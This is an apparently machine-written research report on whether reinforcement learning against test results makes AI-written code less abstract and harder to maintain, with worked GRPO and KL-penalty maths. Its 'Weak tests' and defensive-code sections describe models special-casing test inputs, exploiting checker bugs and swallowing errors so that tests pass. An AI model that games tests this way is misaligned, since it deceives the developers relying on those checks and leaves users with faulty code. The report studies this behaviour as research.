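# Whether reinforcement learning on per-task test results makes model-written code less abstract and harder to maintain

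## The question and the terms it needs

A coding model is a large language model (a neural network that produces text one short piece, or token, at a time) specialised for writing and changing software. Broadly, the model first learns to continue text and code, most of which people wrote. It is then trained on separate programming tasks, where a program rewards it when its solution passes a set of tests.

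Passing tests shows that code works now, but shows little about how hard it will be to change later. Most of the money spent on software goes on those later changes. *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) cites industry studies that put 60 to 80 per cent of software's lifetime cost after its release. The worry is that training on isolated tasks scored by tests teaches a model to write narrow code, with a separate branch for each case and little shared structure, which the next programmer will struggle to extend. The opposing expectation is that the model keeps, more or less intact, the habits it learned from an enormous stock of human code.

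### How developers make a coding model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect a very large body of text and source code and adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts each next token well. To do this, the network has to learn the regularities of human code, such as how programmers name things, when they move a repeated calculation into a function, and how they cut corners. The result is a base model, which can continue a half-written file but does not reliably carry out requests. Some developers start from an existing model. The Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, took the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on a mixture of mostly code, briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning.

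Instruction tuning comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Developers show the model requests together with good responses, and it learns to imitate the responses. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe in which a large share of the coding examples came from recordings of AI agents at work. A model can therefore take on the habits of other models before reinforcement learning begins.

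In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scored attempts rather than by copying examples. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the programs or actions it may produce. Training shifts probability towards those that scored well. In this setting, the model usually works as an agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. The harness is the software that supplies the agent's tools and instructions. When the agent finishes, it submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the files of an existing project.

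The patch is then checked with a test suite. A test is a short program that runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer, and a suite is a collection of tests. The agent cannot see hidden tests while it works; the training or benchmark software runs them afterwards. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) defines a task as a description, a working copy of the project and a set of validation tests, and counts a patch as correct if and only if it passes all the tests. The team takes most of its tasks from changes that developers made to real projects. Some of the tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, to show that the fault is fixed. Others already pass and must keep passing, to check that the patch hasn't broken what worked before. The team uses the developers' original change, called the "golden patch", to help write the task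 description, but the agent's patch need not resemble it.

The test result becomes a numerical reward, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), one episode of training is one software issue, and each batch holds 64 attempts at each of 16 issues. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, describe a common algorithm for learning from a group of attempts at the same task. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, each passing attempt gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58, and the update makes the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less so. The episode then ends, and no later work builds on the patch.

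A per-task outcome reward is a training reward that depends only on whether the finished solution to one task succeeds, usually by passing tests. It does not depend on what happens to the code later. Two patches that pass get the same reward, however much their designs differ. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance on such end-of-task signals as typical for software agents. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) objects that a pass-or-fail score cannot distinguish between attempts whose debugging differs widely in quality.

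Industrial training combines test results with other rewards and penalties. The KwaiKAT Team gives the most weight to whether all tests pass, but it also penalizes clumsy tool use and gives partial credit to failed attempts that found the right files or passed some tests. A second model scores how carefully the agent diagnosed the fault and checked the repair. Most of these additions concern the agent's conduct. The Cursor team also rewards properties of the code itself, including succinctness and coding style, and penalizes the agent for long work. It adds a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from an earlier version of itself. So the code of a released model doesn't reliably show what a test-only reward produces.

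### A price calculator, written twice

Suppose a shop sells in three countries and needs a function that adds sales tax to a net price. One version gives each country its own branch:

```python
def total(net, country):
    if country == "DE":
        return round(net * 1.19, 2)
    elif country == "FR":
        return round(net * 1.20, 2)
    elif country == "IT":
        return round(net * 1.22, 2)
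```

Another keeps the rates in a table and does the calculation once:

```python
RATES = {"DE": 0.19, "FR": 0.20, "IT": 0.22}

def total(net, country):
    return round(net * (1 + RATES[country]), 2)
```

The tests run each version on a net price of 100 for each country and compare the results with 119, 120 and 122. Both versions pass, so a per-task outcome reward gives both the same score. Neither version uses special-casing, which is writing code that handles the tested inputs without solving the general problem. A special-cased version would return 119 whenever it received 100 and "DE", but would be useless for any other price.

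Suppose the shop now opens in Spain, where the rate is 21 per cent. In the table version, a programmer adds one entry. In the branching version, she adds a branch and copies the multiplication and rounding into it, which takes only two lines. But if the code for invoices, refunds and quotations each has its own chain of branches, she has to find and edit every chain. If she misses one, that function returns an empty value for Spain without any error, and the fault shows up somewhere else. The table version would stop at once with an error naming the missing country. If the shop later changes its rounding rule, she must edit four lines in every chain, but only one line in the table version's shared function.

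Abstraction means putting shared logic in one general function, type or interface instead of repeating it or writing a branch for each case. The table version is the more abstract of the two, and writing it means guessing that later rules will have the same form as the earlier ones. Abstraction makes code easier to change when that guess is right. If the fourth country had charged a fixed fee per parcel on top of the percentage, the table would have had no place for the fee, and the programmer would have had to rework both the table and the function. The branching version would have needed only one more branch.

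Maintainability is the wider term: how easily and safely whoever works on the code next can understand, change and extend it. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010, in the 2023 wording reproduced by arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software architecture, ties it to how effectively and efficiently "the intended maintainers" can modify a product. A reference page on this family of standards, *Maintainability*, divides the property into five:

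- modularity, where a change to one component barely affects the others;
- reusability, where a part can serve in more than one system;
- analysability, the ease of finding what a change will touch or why something failed;
- modifiability, the ease of making a change without introducing defects;
- testability, the ease of setting test criteria and checking them.

Abstraction affects most of these qualities but guarantees none of them. A general function with six obscure parameters may be reusable and still very hard to analyse. How maintainable code is also depends on who maintains it. arc42 quotes a technical report by Kazman and colleagues as saying that the measured effort may vary with the skill and knowledge of the person doing the work. The next maintainer of agent-written code may be another agent, and changes that are easy for an agent may not be easy for a person.

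### Two kinds of measurement

The ISO wording can be read as defining maintainability either as a capability inherent in the product or as something its maintainers experience. Ways of measuring maintainability fall into roughly the same two groups.

A static measure is a quality score that a program calculates from the text of the code without running it. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. In practice, it is the number of decision points plus one, according to SciTools' *McCabe*, a documentation page for a code-analysis tool. The branching calculator has three decisions, so it scores 4, and adding Spain raises the score to 5. The table version scores 1 with or without Spain. Other static measures count duplicated lines or the warnings from a linter, a program that checks code against rules on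 matters such as unused imports and overlong functions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of techniques for improving model-written code, describes a composite measure, the Maintainability Index, which combines lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and a count of operators and operands.

Static measures take little effort and give repeatable results, but they don't show whether the code's structure suits the changes people later need to make. In the parcel fee example, the table version would still score a perfect 1 even after it became the harder version to change. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026) treats maintainability as a construct, meaning the abstract property of interest, and cyclomatic complexity as an indicator of structural complexity, not a validated measure of maintainability.

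A behavioural measure records what happens when somebody has to work with the code. The most direct kind sets a follow-on task, a later change that must build on code from an earlier task, and observes whether it succeeds and how much rewriting it takes. Wang and colleagues formalise the idea. Suppose the requirements change $n$ times, and let $e_1$ be the effort of adapting the original code to the first change, $e_2$ the effort of adapting the result to the second, and so on. The maintenance cost of the original code is then the expected value of

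$$e_1 + \gamma e_2 + \gamma^2 e_3 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} e_n$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later changes less weight. Nobody can sample every possible future, so they keep only the first step and average over several changes of four types: a new function, a new interface, a different data structure, stricter error handling. The shortcut makes the measure affordable. It also removes the slow accumulation of trouble over many changes, which is a large part of what people fear from unmaintainable code.

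People can make the changes instead of models. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, most of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then received randomly assigned solutions from the first group and extended them without an AI assistant. The plan for the experiment, published as *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), measures maintainability mainly by how easily a new developer can add features to existing code.

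The other behavioural measure is whether a project's own maintainers would review a change and accept it into the main codebase. A patch they would accept is called mergeable. Maintainers consider local conventions and design, which tests rarely cover, but their verdict is partly a prediction of future trouble. Behavioural measures cover only the changes and maintainers that the experimenter chose. Some benchmarks combine behavioural and static measures by computing static scores after each step in a chain of follow-on tasks.

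### Three claims, three comparisons

"Reinforcement learning on tests makes model-written code unmaintainable" packs several claims together, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that agent code is less maintainable than human code. Testing it requires comparing agent and human solutions to the same tasks in the same projects, using the same measure for both. If people judge the code, they must not know who wrote it. Review could still explain a gap, because a human patch from a project's history has often been reviewed and revised, while an agent's patch may be a first submission. Even a fair comparison would not show whether reinforcement learning caused the gap, since a model might write worse code than good programmers simply because it learned from a lot of mediocre code.

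A stronger claim is that the code became less maintainable during reinforcement learning. Testing this requires comparing the same model immediately before and after that stage, on the same tasks, with the same prompts and tools. A base model can barely operate as an agent, so the earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) is normally the instruction-tuned one, which may already imitate other agents. The later checkpoint will probably solve harder tasks, which may need longer and more tangled code, so a fair comparison includes only tasks that both checkpoints solve. Comparing a company's older and newer releases is a poor substitute, since the pretraining data, model size and instructions may all have changed.

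The claim that the per-task outcome reward caused the decline is stronger still. To test it, researchers must train copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks, with the same algorithm and amount of training, and change only the reward. Robeyns and Aitchison set up two such runs. One rewards correct formatting, passed tests and a static quality score, and the control leaves out the quality score. A difference between the runs would show that the content of the reward matters, but not that the control run made the code worse, because it might only have failed to improve it. To show that the code got worse, researchers must also include the starting checkpoint in the comparison, and they should judge the code by a measure that the training didn't reward.

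Several other causes could produce similar code. One is length bias, where training favours longer output regardless of its quality. Kadam names two plausible sources, reward models that favour long answers and a bias in the arithmetic of the GRPO training algorithm, and notes that the research behind them did not study code quality directly. The GRPO bias comes from the algorithm, so it could distort training under any reward. The Cursor team removed the term that causes it. Researchers can separate its effect from the reward's by repeating the run with a corrected algorithm and the same reward.

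Preference training is another possible cause. It trains a model on judgments about which of two answers is better, and the judges may prefer code that looks thorough. Testing this explanation requires comparing training runs with and without that stage. Prompts and tools are the easiest alternative cause to check, because anyone with access to the finished model can vary them while keeping the model fixed. For example, they can prompt the same model for minimal edits or for elaborate error handling.

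## What a per-task reward favours in theory

Part of the answer follows from the formula that training maximises. Let $q$ be a programming task, $o$ a finished attempt at it, and $R(q,o)$ its reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\,[R(q,o)],$$

the average reward over tasks and over the policy's attempts at them. With rewards of 1 and 0, this average is the expected pass rate.

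Developers do train on this objective. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that methods for generating programs from written descriptions share functional correctness as their basic reward. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes training a production coding agent with the pass-or-fail result of pytest, a standard Python testing tool, as the reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from a version of the objective that also subtracts a KL penalty, then drop the penalty. They reason that it mainly keeps the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary with a rule-based checker.

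### Two passing programs, one advantage

In symbols, the score that GRPO gives attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, known as its advantage, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of attempt $i$ gets the same advantage. If $k$ of the $G$ attempts pass, a passing attempt gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and a failing one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. The branching and table versions of the price calculator both pass, so within one group they get the same advantage. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which reports practical experience with rewards for coding agents, describes the inability to distinguish between levels of solution quality as a limit of binary rewards.

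If all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the task contributes no gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026) call such a group silent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 90 per cent pass rate and eight attempts, that is 43 per cent of groups. So once a model reliably solves a task, the reward has hardly any effect on how the model solves it.

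Bay and Yearick also prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the update for one task is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which the weights would move to make the passing attempts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the failing ones. The update therefore reinforces whatever distinguishes passing attempts from failing ones. If long chains of branches are equally common in both, the update doesn't systematically push the model to write more or fewer of them. The reward doesn't measure quality, so the code would get worse only if something else connected poor structure with passing.

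*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised policy that picks one outcome from a list and has a separate adjustable score for each. When two outcomes earn the same reward and some attempts still fail, the more common outcome becomes more common relative to the other. The paper's equation implies that the logarithm of the ratio between the two grows at a rate equal to the failure rate times the difference in their shares, so this change slows as failures become rare. The same effect would amplify whichever coding style a model already preferred, so a model that wrote mostly clean code after pretraining would come to write cleaner code.

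### Defensive code

Practitioners most often suspect that per-task rewards favour defensive code, meaning checks, fallbacks and exception handlers for conditions that cannot or should not occur. An exception is an error signal that stops a running program unless some code catches it. Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, complained that language models had become "mortally terrified of exceptions". He blamed reinforcement learning, though he said he did not know what the laboratories were doing. He also posted a parody of an agent dividing one number by another.

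Other programmers have supplied the reasoning. An uncaught exception usually fails the test, while an unnecessary check costs little or nothing, so training should favour code that keeps running whatever happens. Here is a defensive version of the price calculator:

```python
def total(net, country):
    try:
        return round(net * (1 + RATES.get(country, 0)), 2)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
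```

The defensive version passes the three original tests. It charges no tax for a country missing from the table, and it returns zero if the price arrives as text. Suppose another test processes a batch of orders, including one from Spain, which is not in the table, and checks only that the batch finishes. The plain table version stops with an error and fails the test. The defensive version passes, and the shop undercharges its Spanish customers until somebody notices.

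This explanation is a conjecture. Neither Karpathy nor the programmers who agree with him compared training runs, and instruction tuning or preference training could produce the same habit. The argument also depends on the tests, because many suites check that bad input raises an error, and code that hides the error fails those checks. An agent that can run its own code can find a real crash and fix the cause, which makes blanket precautions less useful, although the agent still can't run the hidden tests.

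If the conjecture is right, defensive code should become more common during reinforcement learning on test results, especially on tasks whose tests check only that a long process finishes. It should become less common when developers add tests that require the code to raise an error on bad input.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation could strengthen the effect. Liu and colleagues point out that the division gives relatively more weight to tasks that nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. If 63 of 64 attempts pass, the single failure gets an advantage of −7.9. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, the coefficient that scales the update is 25 per cent of its value when half the attempts pass, compared with 6 per cent without the division. If a rare crash caused the failure, training therefore still noticeably encourages preventing such crashes, even when the task is otherwise easy.

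### How a small advantage could change a style

Suppose patchy code, full of extra branches and unnecessary checks, passes slightly more often than clean code. To illustrate with made-up numbers, say that before training 80 per cent of a model's programs are clean and 20 per cent are patchy, and that clean programs pass 80 per cent of the time and patchy ones 84 per cent.

If training only filters out failing programs, the share of clean programs changes little. Out of 1,000 programs, 800 are clean and 640 of those pass, while 200 are patchy and 168 of those pass. Filtering therefore lowers the clean share from 80 per cent to 79.2 per cent (640 of 808).

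The result can be very different if training rewards a choice of style. To see why, consider the objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, measured from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises it:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward of option $x$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a standard method for constrained maximisation. At the best policy, $r(x) - \beta \log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ must have the same value for every option, since otherwise moving a little probability from one option to another would improve the objective. Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives the formula. Each option keeps its original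 probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now suppose the options are complete programs. The reward multiplies the weight of each passing program by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the weight of each failing one unchanged. At $\beta = 0.04$ the factor is about 72 billion, so failing programs almost vanish, while the passing ones keep their original proportions. The clean share is 79.2 per cent, the same as with filtering, and a weaker penalty cannot lower it.

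If the options are instead the two styles, the reward of each is its average pass rate, 0.84 for patchy code and 0.80 for the other style. The odds of patchy code are then multiplied by $e^{0.04/\beta}$. They start at 0.25 (20 to 80) and rise to 0.68 at $\beta = 0.04$ and to 13.6 at $\beta = 0.01$.

| What the policy can choose | β | Clean share | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 80% | 80.8% |
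| Individual programs | 0.04 or 0.01 | 79.2% | almost 100% |
| Only a style | 0.04 | 60% | 81.6% |
| Only a style | 0.01 | 7% | 83.7% |

A policy that chooses individual programs can drop the clean programs that fail and keep those that pass, but a policy that chooses only a style can avoid those failures only by writing clean code less often. The style-only policy gives up most of its clean programs for an improvement of about three percentage points.

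Which of the two cases applies depends on whether the model can tell, before it commits to a style, which programs will pass. No real model can do so perfectly on tasks it has never seen, and Korbak and colleagues note that a network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Besides changing which style the model chooses, training can also teach it to write clean code with fewer mistakes. If clean code comes to pass as often as patchy code, the reward no longer favours patchy code. If clean code passes more often, the formula favours clean code, and with the pass rates swapped, the clean share rises to 92 per cent at $\beta = 0.04$.

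There is some evidence that training acts on broader habits as well as on individual answers. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, calculated how an update that reinforces one solution to a maths problem changes the probability of another. Reinforcing a solution tended to make others that used the same method more likely, and had a weak or negative effect on those that used a different method. They also prove, under idealised conditions, that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent one method from taking over once the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$. In the illustration, patchy code reaches 99 per cent when the gap is about six times $\beta$. The experiment used maths problems, though, and clean and patchy code may not separate as neatly as methods of solving those problems.

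Without a KL penalty, the best policy for choosing between styles would never choose clean code, but training would take time to reach it. A batch of 1,024 attempts, the size used in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, would contain about 819 clean attempts and 205 patchy ones. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference in pass rate is about 3 percentage points, nearly as large as the true difference of 4. Over a hundred batches, it falls to 0.3 points. A long training run could therefore exploit a difference too small to detect in a single batch, while a difference of a few tenths of a point might remain indistinguishable from noise.

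### Refactoring without a reward

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. Suppose an agent has written a patch that passes the tests but adds a fourth copy of a calculation that already appears in three places. The agent could merge the four copies into one function. Under a per-task outcome reward, it receives 1 if it stops here or refactors correctly, and 0 if it refactors and makes a mistake that the tests catch. Refactoring at this point therefore can't increase the agent's reward but could reduce it.

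Even a small risk of breaking a patch can discourage refactoring. If refactoring breaks 2 per cent of otherwise successful patches and the agent can't tell in advance which ones, the odds of refactoring fall by a factor of about 7 under the style-level formula at $\beta = 0.01$. Refactoring also takes steps, which matters when an agent has a limited budget or when developers penalize long work, as the Cursor team does. An agent that can rerun the existing tests and undo a bad change faces less risk, because it then loses the reward only for mistakes that the hidden tests alone would catch.

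Under this mechanism, models would tend to write small, local patches that copy existing logic and leave shared code alone, even if such patches were no more likely to pass the tests. The tendency should be strongest where changes affect many files and step limits are tight, and weaker where running the full test suite takes little time or compute. Duplication would then increase from one task to the next even if each patch looked reasonable on its own.

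### Length bias in GRPO

GRPO's usual objective averages the contributions of an attempt's tokens, so each token of a 500-token attempt counts four times as much as each token of a 2,000-token attempt with the same advantage. According to Liu and colleagues, the update therefore favours shorter attempts among those that pass, but longer ones among those that fail, because a long failing attempt is penalized less per token.

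Which effect dominates depends on how often the model succeeds. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that under GRPO, training only on correct answers tends to shorten responses, while training only on incorrect ones tends to lengthen them. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that responses therefore get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low. It describes the overall effect in GRPO as fairly small, because passing and failing attempts roughly balance, but finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that uses the probability of the whole response.

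A weakness of length bias as an explanation for bloated but working code is that it favours brevity among the attempts that pass. For length bias to cause the bloat, verbosity would have to carry over from failed attempts to successful ones. The length also includes the model's reasoning and, for an agent, its commands, so the final program may be only a small part of it. According to Kadam, nobody seems to have directly measured whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

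Liu and colleagues also propose a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and by standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says the change prevents extra length from diluting the penalty for a wrong answer. If length bias causes the bloat, code should become longer mainly on tasks the model often fails, and Dr. GRPO should remove the effect.

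A deliberate reward for brevity works differently because it can separate attempts that all pass the tests. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when all attempts in a group are correct, any additional reward, such as one for length, dominates the advantage. If half of the passing attempts receive 1.00 and the other half 0.99 because they are longer, GRPO's division by the standard deviation produces advantages of +1 and −1. Even a minor length penalty can then decide which working code the model learns to write. The penalty might favour compressed code that is hard to read, or a shared function over four copies. A small reward for quality would be amplified in the same way.

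### Weak tests

So far, this section has assumed that code that passes the tests works. Weak tests also accept code that doesn't work, so a model can get the reward by special-casing the test inputs. The special-cased price calculator passes its tests as reliably as the versions that do the calculation. On a hard task, storing the answers may be much easier than finding the general solution, in which case special-cased programs pass more often than general ones.

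*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined realistic bugs in the programs that check answers, using small controlled settings for mathematics, structured tool calls and code. The bugs made the checkers accept whole categories of wrong answers. Searching for high-scoring answers, or training a simple policy on the scores, then produced answers with high reward but low correctness. A checker bug that affects few of a model's initial attempts can therefore affect many of its attempts after training.

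More varied hidden inputs should reduce special-casing, because stored answers fail on inputs they don't cover. But better tests of behaviour would leave much of the maintainability problem unsolved. The branching calculator gives the right answer for every price in every supported country, so no test of its outputs can distinguish it from the table version. If better tests remove the duplicated branches as well as the hard-coded answers, something other than weak tests must explain why the branches improved.

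### When abstraction pays within the episode

The reasoning above applies only if the episode ends before anyone has to change the code. On a long task, the agent has to change code it wrote earlier, and poor structure can make it lose the reward.

A longer task can make the same reward favour more abstract code, even though the reward never measures quality. Suppose a program uses the same rule in four places. The agent can leave four copies, or it can write one shared function, with a 10 per cent chance of getting the function wrong and failing. Each later change to the rule takes four edits with the copies and one with the shared function, and each edit has a 2 per cent chance of a mistake that fails the task. With no later changes, the copies succeed 100 per cent of the time and the shared function 90 per cent. After one change, the figures are 92 and 88 per cent. After two, the shared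 function is slightly ahead, at 86 per cent against 85, and after ten it leads by 74 to 45.

Some benchmarks already have this form. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 substantial requests on one codebase. Each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. In one task, the agent builds the storage layer of a database and later has to add indexes that rely on it. Most steps retest earlier behaviour, so an agent that breaks old work generally loses the reward for the new step. The tests check the program almost entirely through its external interface, so good structure is not rewarded directly and helps only by making later steps easier.

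The strongest of nine models completed every step in 18.5 per cent of its attempts, but this doesn't show that its designs deteriorated. The tasks average about eight steps, and a model that passed each step independently 82 per cent of the time would complete about the same share with no deterioration. *Multi-step SWE* also tests finished models, so it can't show what training on such chains of steps would do.

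The argument for long tasks holds only if later failures come from poor structure, but they might come from plain bugs left by earlier steps. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) makes a comparison that can separate the two causes. It gives agents the same later tasks on top of both earlier agent changes and the developers' own code, then compares cases where the inherited agent code fails earlier tests with cases where it passes them. If the extra difficulty appears only when the inherited code fails, agents need to make fewer mistakes, and there is little evidence that better abstraction would help them. If the difficulty remains when the code passes, structure becomes a more likely explanation.

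Even where structure does matter, a single reward at the end of a long episode is a weak training signal. GRPO gives the same advantage to an early design decision and to every later command, so it takes many comparisons to find out which of them helped. Success is also rare on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time, then in 66 per cent of groups of eight the attempts all pass or all fail, and those groups provide no gradient. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a task needs 69 attempts per group to provide 95 per cent of the learning signal that a very large group would, and attempts lasting several hours are expensive.

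If the argument is correct, a model trained on chains of dependent changes should write more shared structure than a copy trained on the same changes as separate tasks. The difference should be largest in code from the early steps, because nothing in the episode builds on the last step. The structure would also suit the agent that continues the work, and that agent may tolerate long files or obscure names that a human maintainer would find difficult.

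## What reinforcement learning keeps from pretraining

Reinforcement learning makes some of the programs a model already writes more likely and others less likely, so the final model's coding style depends partly on the style it started with. Some of the human code a model learns from in pretraining is messy, so a model that kept all its habits from pretraining would keep bad ones too.

### Duplication in human code

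In *DéjàVu* (2017), Lopes and colleagues looked for copied files in 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks. Of more than 400 million files, only 85 million were distinct, so roughly four in five were copies of the others.

JavaScript accounts for much of this. Fudzilla (2017), a technology news site, reported that 6 per cent of the JavaScript files were distinct, compared with 60 per cent of the Java files. According to Lopes's slides, *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, 262 million of the about 430 million files were JavaScript. Without JavaScript, the share of distinct files rises from about 20 to about 40 per cent.

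Many of the copies are whole files, or even entire libraries, that programmers pasted into their projects. A copied library may itself be well structured. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often people repeat a calculation within one project, which is the duplication that abstraction removes.

The same file can turn up many times in the data used to train code models. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, found that duplicates sometimes inflated the models' measured performance by up to 100 per cent. Developers can delete identical files before training, but this doesn't remove repetition within a program, such as four copies of the same tax calculation.

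### Model code before test rewards

Early chat models already wrote code with many maintainability problems. *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* (Liu, 2023) examined 4,066 Java and Python programs that ChatGPT wrote for 2,033 tasks. Static analysis found maintainability issues in 1,930 of them, or 47 per cent. Only 1,310 of the programs were incorrect, so at least 620 of the 2,756 correct ones, more than a fifth, must have had maintainability issues. Asking ChatGPT to repair its own code, with help from the analysis tools, improved quality by more than 20 per cent but left many of the problems unfixed.

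Other early comparisons used human code as the baseline. Kadam cites one in which Java code from Gemini Pro, ChatGPT, Codex and Falcon had more code smells (surface signs of poor design) than professionally written solutions, and the gap grew with task complexity. Another found that model code tended to be shorter than the reference solutions but more complicated.

The 2023 figures describe model code before test-based rewards became central, but they can't serve as a baseline for a model with no reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT by reinforcement learning on human preferences. Finding issues in half of an agent's programs today would not show that its code had got worse, because ChatGPT's programs were about that bad in 2023. That poor starting point doesn't rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning made the code worse.

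### Forgetting

Reinforcement learning might remove good design habits if it erased much of what a model knew. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how much it erases. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Some copies learned by imitating written answers, and others learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty.

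The team repeated the training with dozens of settings and then tested the copies on unrelated skills, including HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems scored by tests. The copies trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task, while their average performance on the unrelated skills barely changed. The copies trained by imitation reached similar scores on the new task only by getting worse at other tasks.

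The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, which measures how far apart their probability distributions are. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. Dropping the negative signal from failed attempts made little difference, so the team attributes the retention to the model's learning from its own attempts.

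They also prove that, under idealised conditions, training on a pass-or-fail reward ends at the policy closest to the starting one among all those that always pass. In the earlier illustration of clean and patchy programs, that policy leaves the share of clean programs almost unchanged. The proof doesn't cover hard programming tasks, where the model can't represent a policy that always passes.

The training included no programming tasks, and the experiments did not measure code style. The HumanEval scores suggest that a model trained on mathematics can still write short functions, but they do not show whether training on code changes how a model writes code.

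The comparison gives a reason to look more closely at instruction tuning. Imitation moved the models further from their starting point than reinforcement learning did, so a model that imitates recordings of other agents could lose more of its original style during instruction tuning than during the reinforcement learning that follows. But the content of the examples matters, since a model that the team trained to imitate a reinforcement-trained model's answers forgot no more than the reinforcement-trained model had.

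*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning changes only 5 to 30 per cent of a model's weights, across seven algorithms and ten models. The model may therefore keep the coding habits it learned from human code, but the small share of changed weights doesn't establish that.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the same pattern in their own runs to bfloat16, a number format so coarse that very small changes are lost in rounding. With a more precise format, the trained models performed identically but the pattern disappeared. Changes in the weights were also a poor predictor of forgetting, explaining 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in the small experiment. Neither team examined code style, and a small change in the weights might be enough to make a model write a chain of branches more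 often than a table.

### One style takes over

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, came closer to observing coding style during reinforcement learning. They pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the pretraining data. It included three collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. The solutions were code in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary prose in OpenMathInstruct2. The team then trained the models on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

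A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections was writing almost all its solutions in TinyGSM's format within the first pass through the problems. In most runs, the model settled on the format that had been most accurate at the start, even if another was more common. One model began with 62 per cent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in TinyGSM's, then switched to TinyGSM's.

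When the pretraining data contained twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but this time the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 solutions and its overall accuracy fell. The result also depended on model size, as a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the three collections came to favour prose.

The team also tracked code style within a single format. They took a model pretrained only on TinyGSM and recorded whether its docstring (the description at the head of a function) copied the question, whether the code had comments, and which quotation marks it used. As training went on, the model conformed more closely to TinyGSM's conventions and settled on one kind of quotation mark. That choice doesn't affect whether a program gets the right answer, so training can evidently make a habit more uniform without rewarding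 it. This is roughly what one would expect from Sinha and colleagues' analysis of equally rewarded outcomes.

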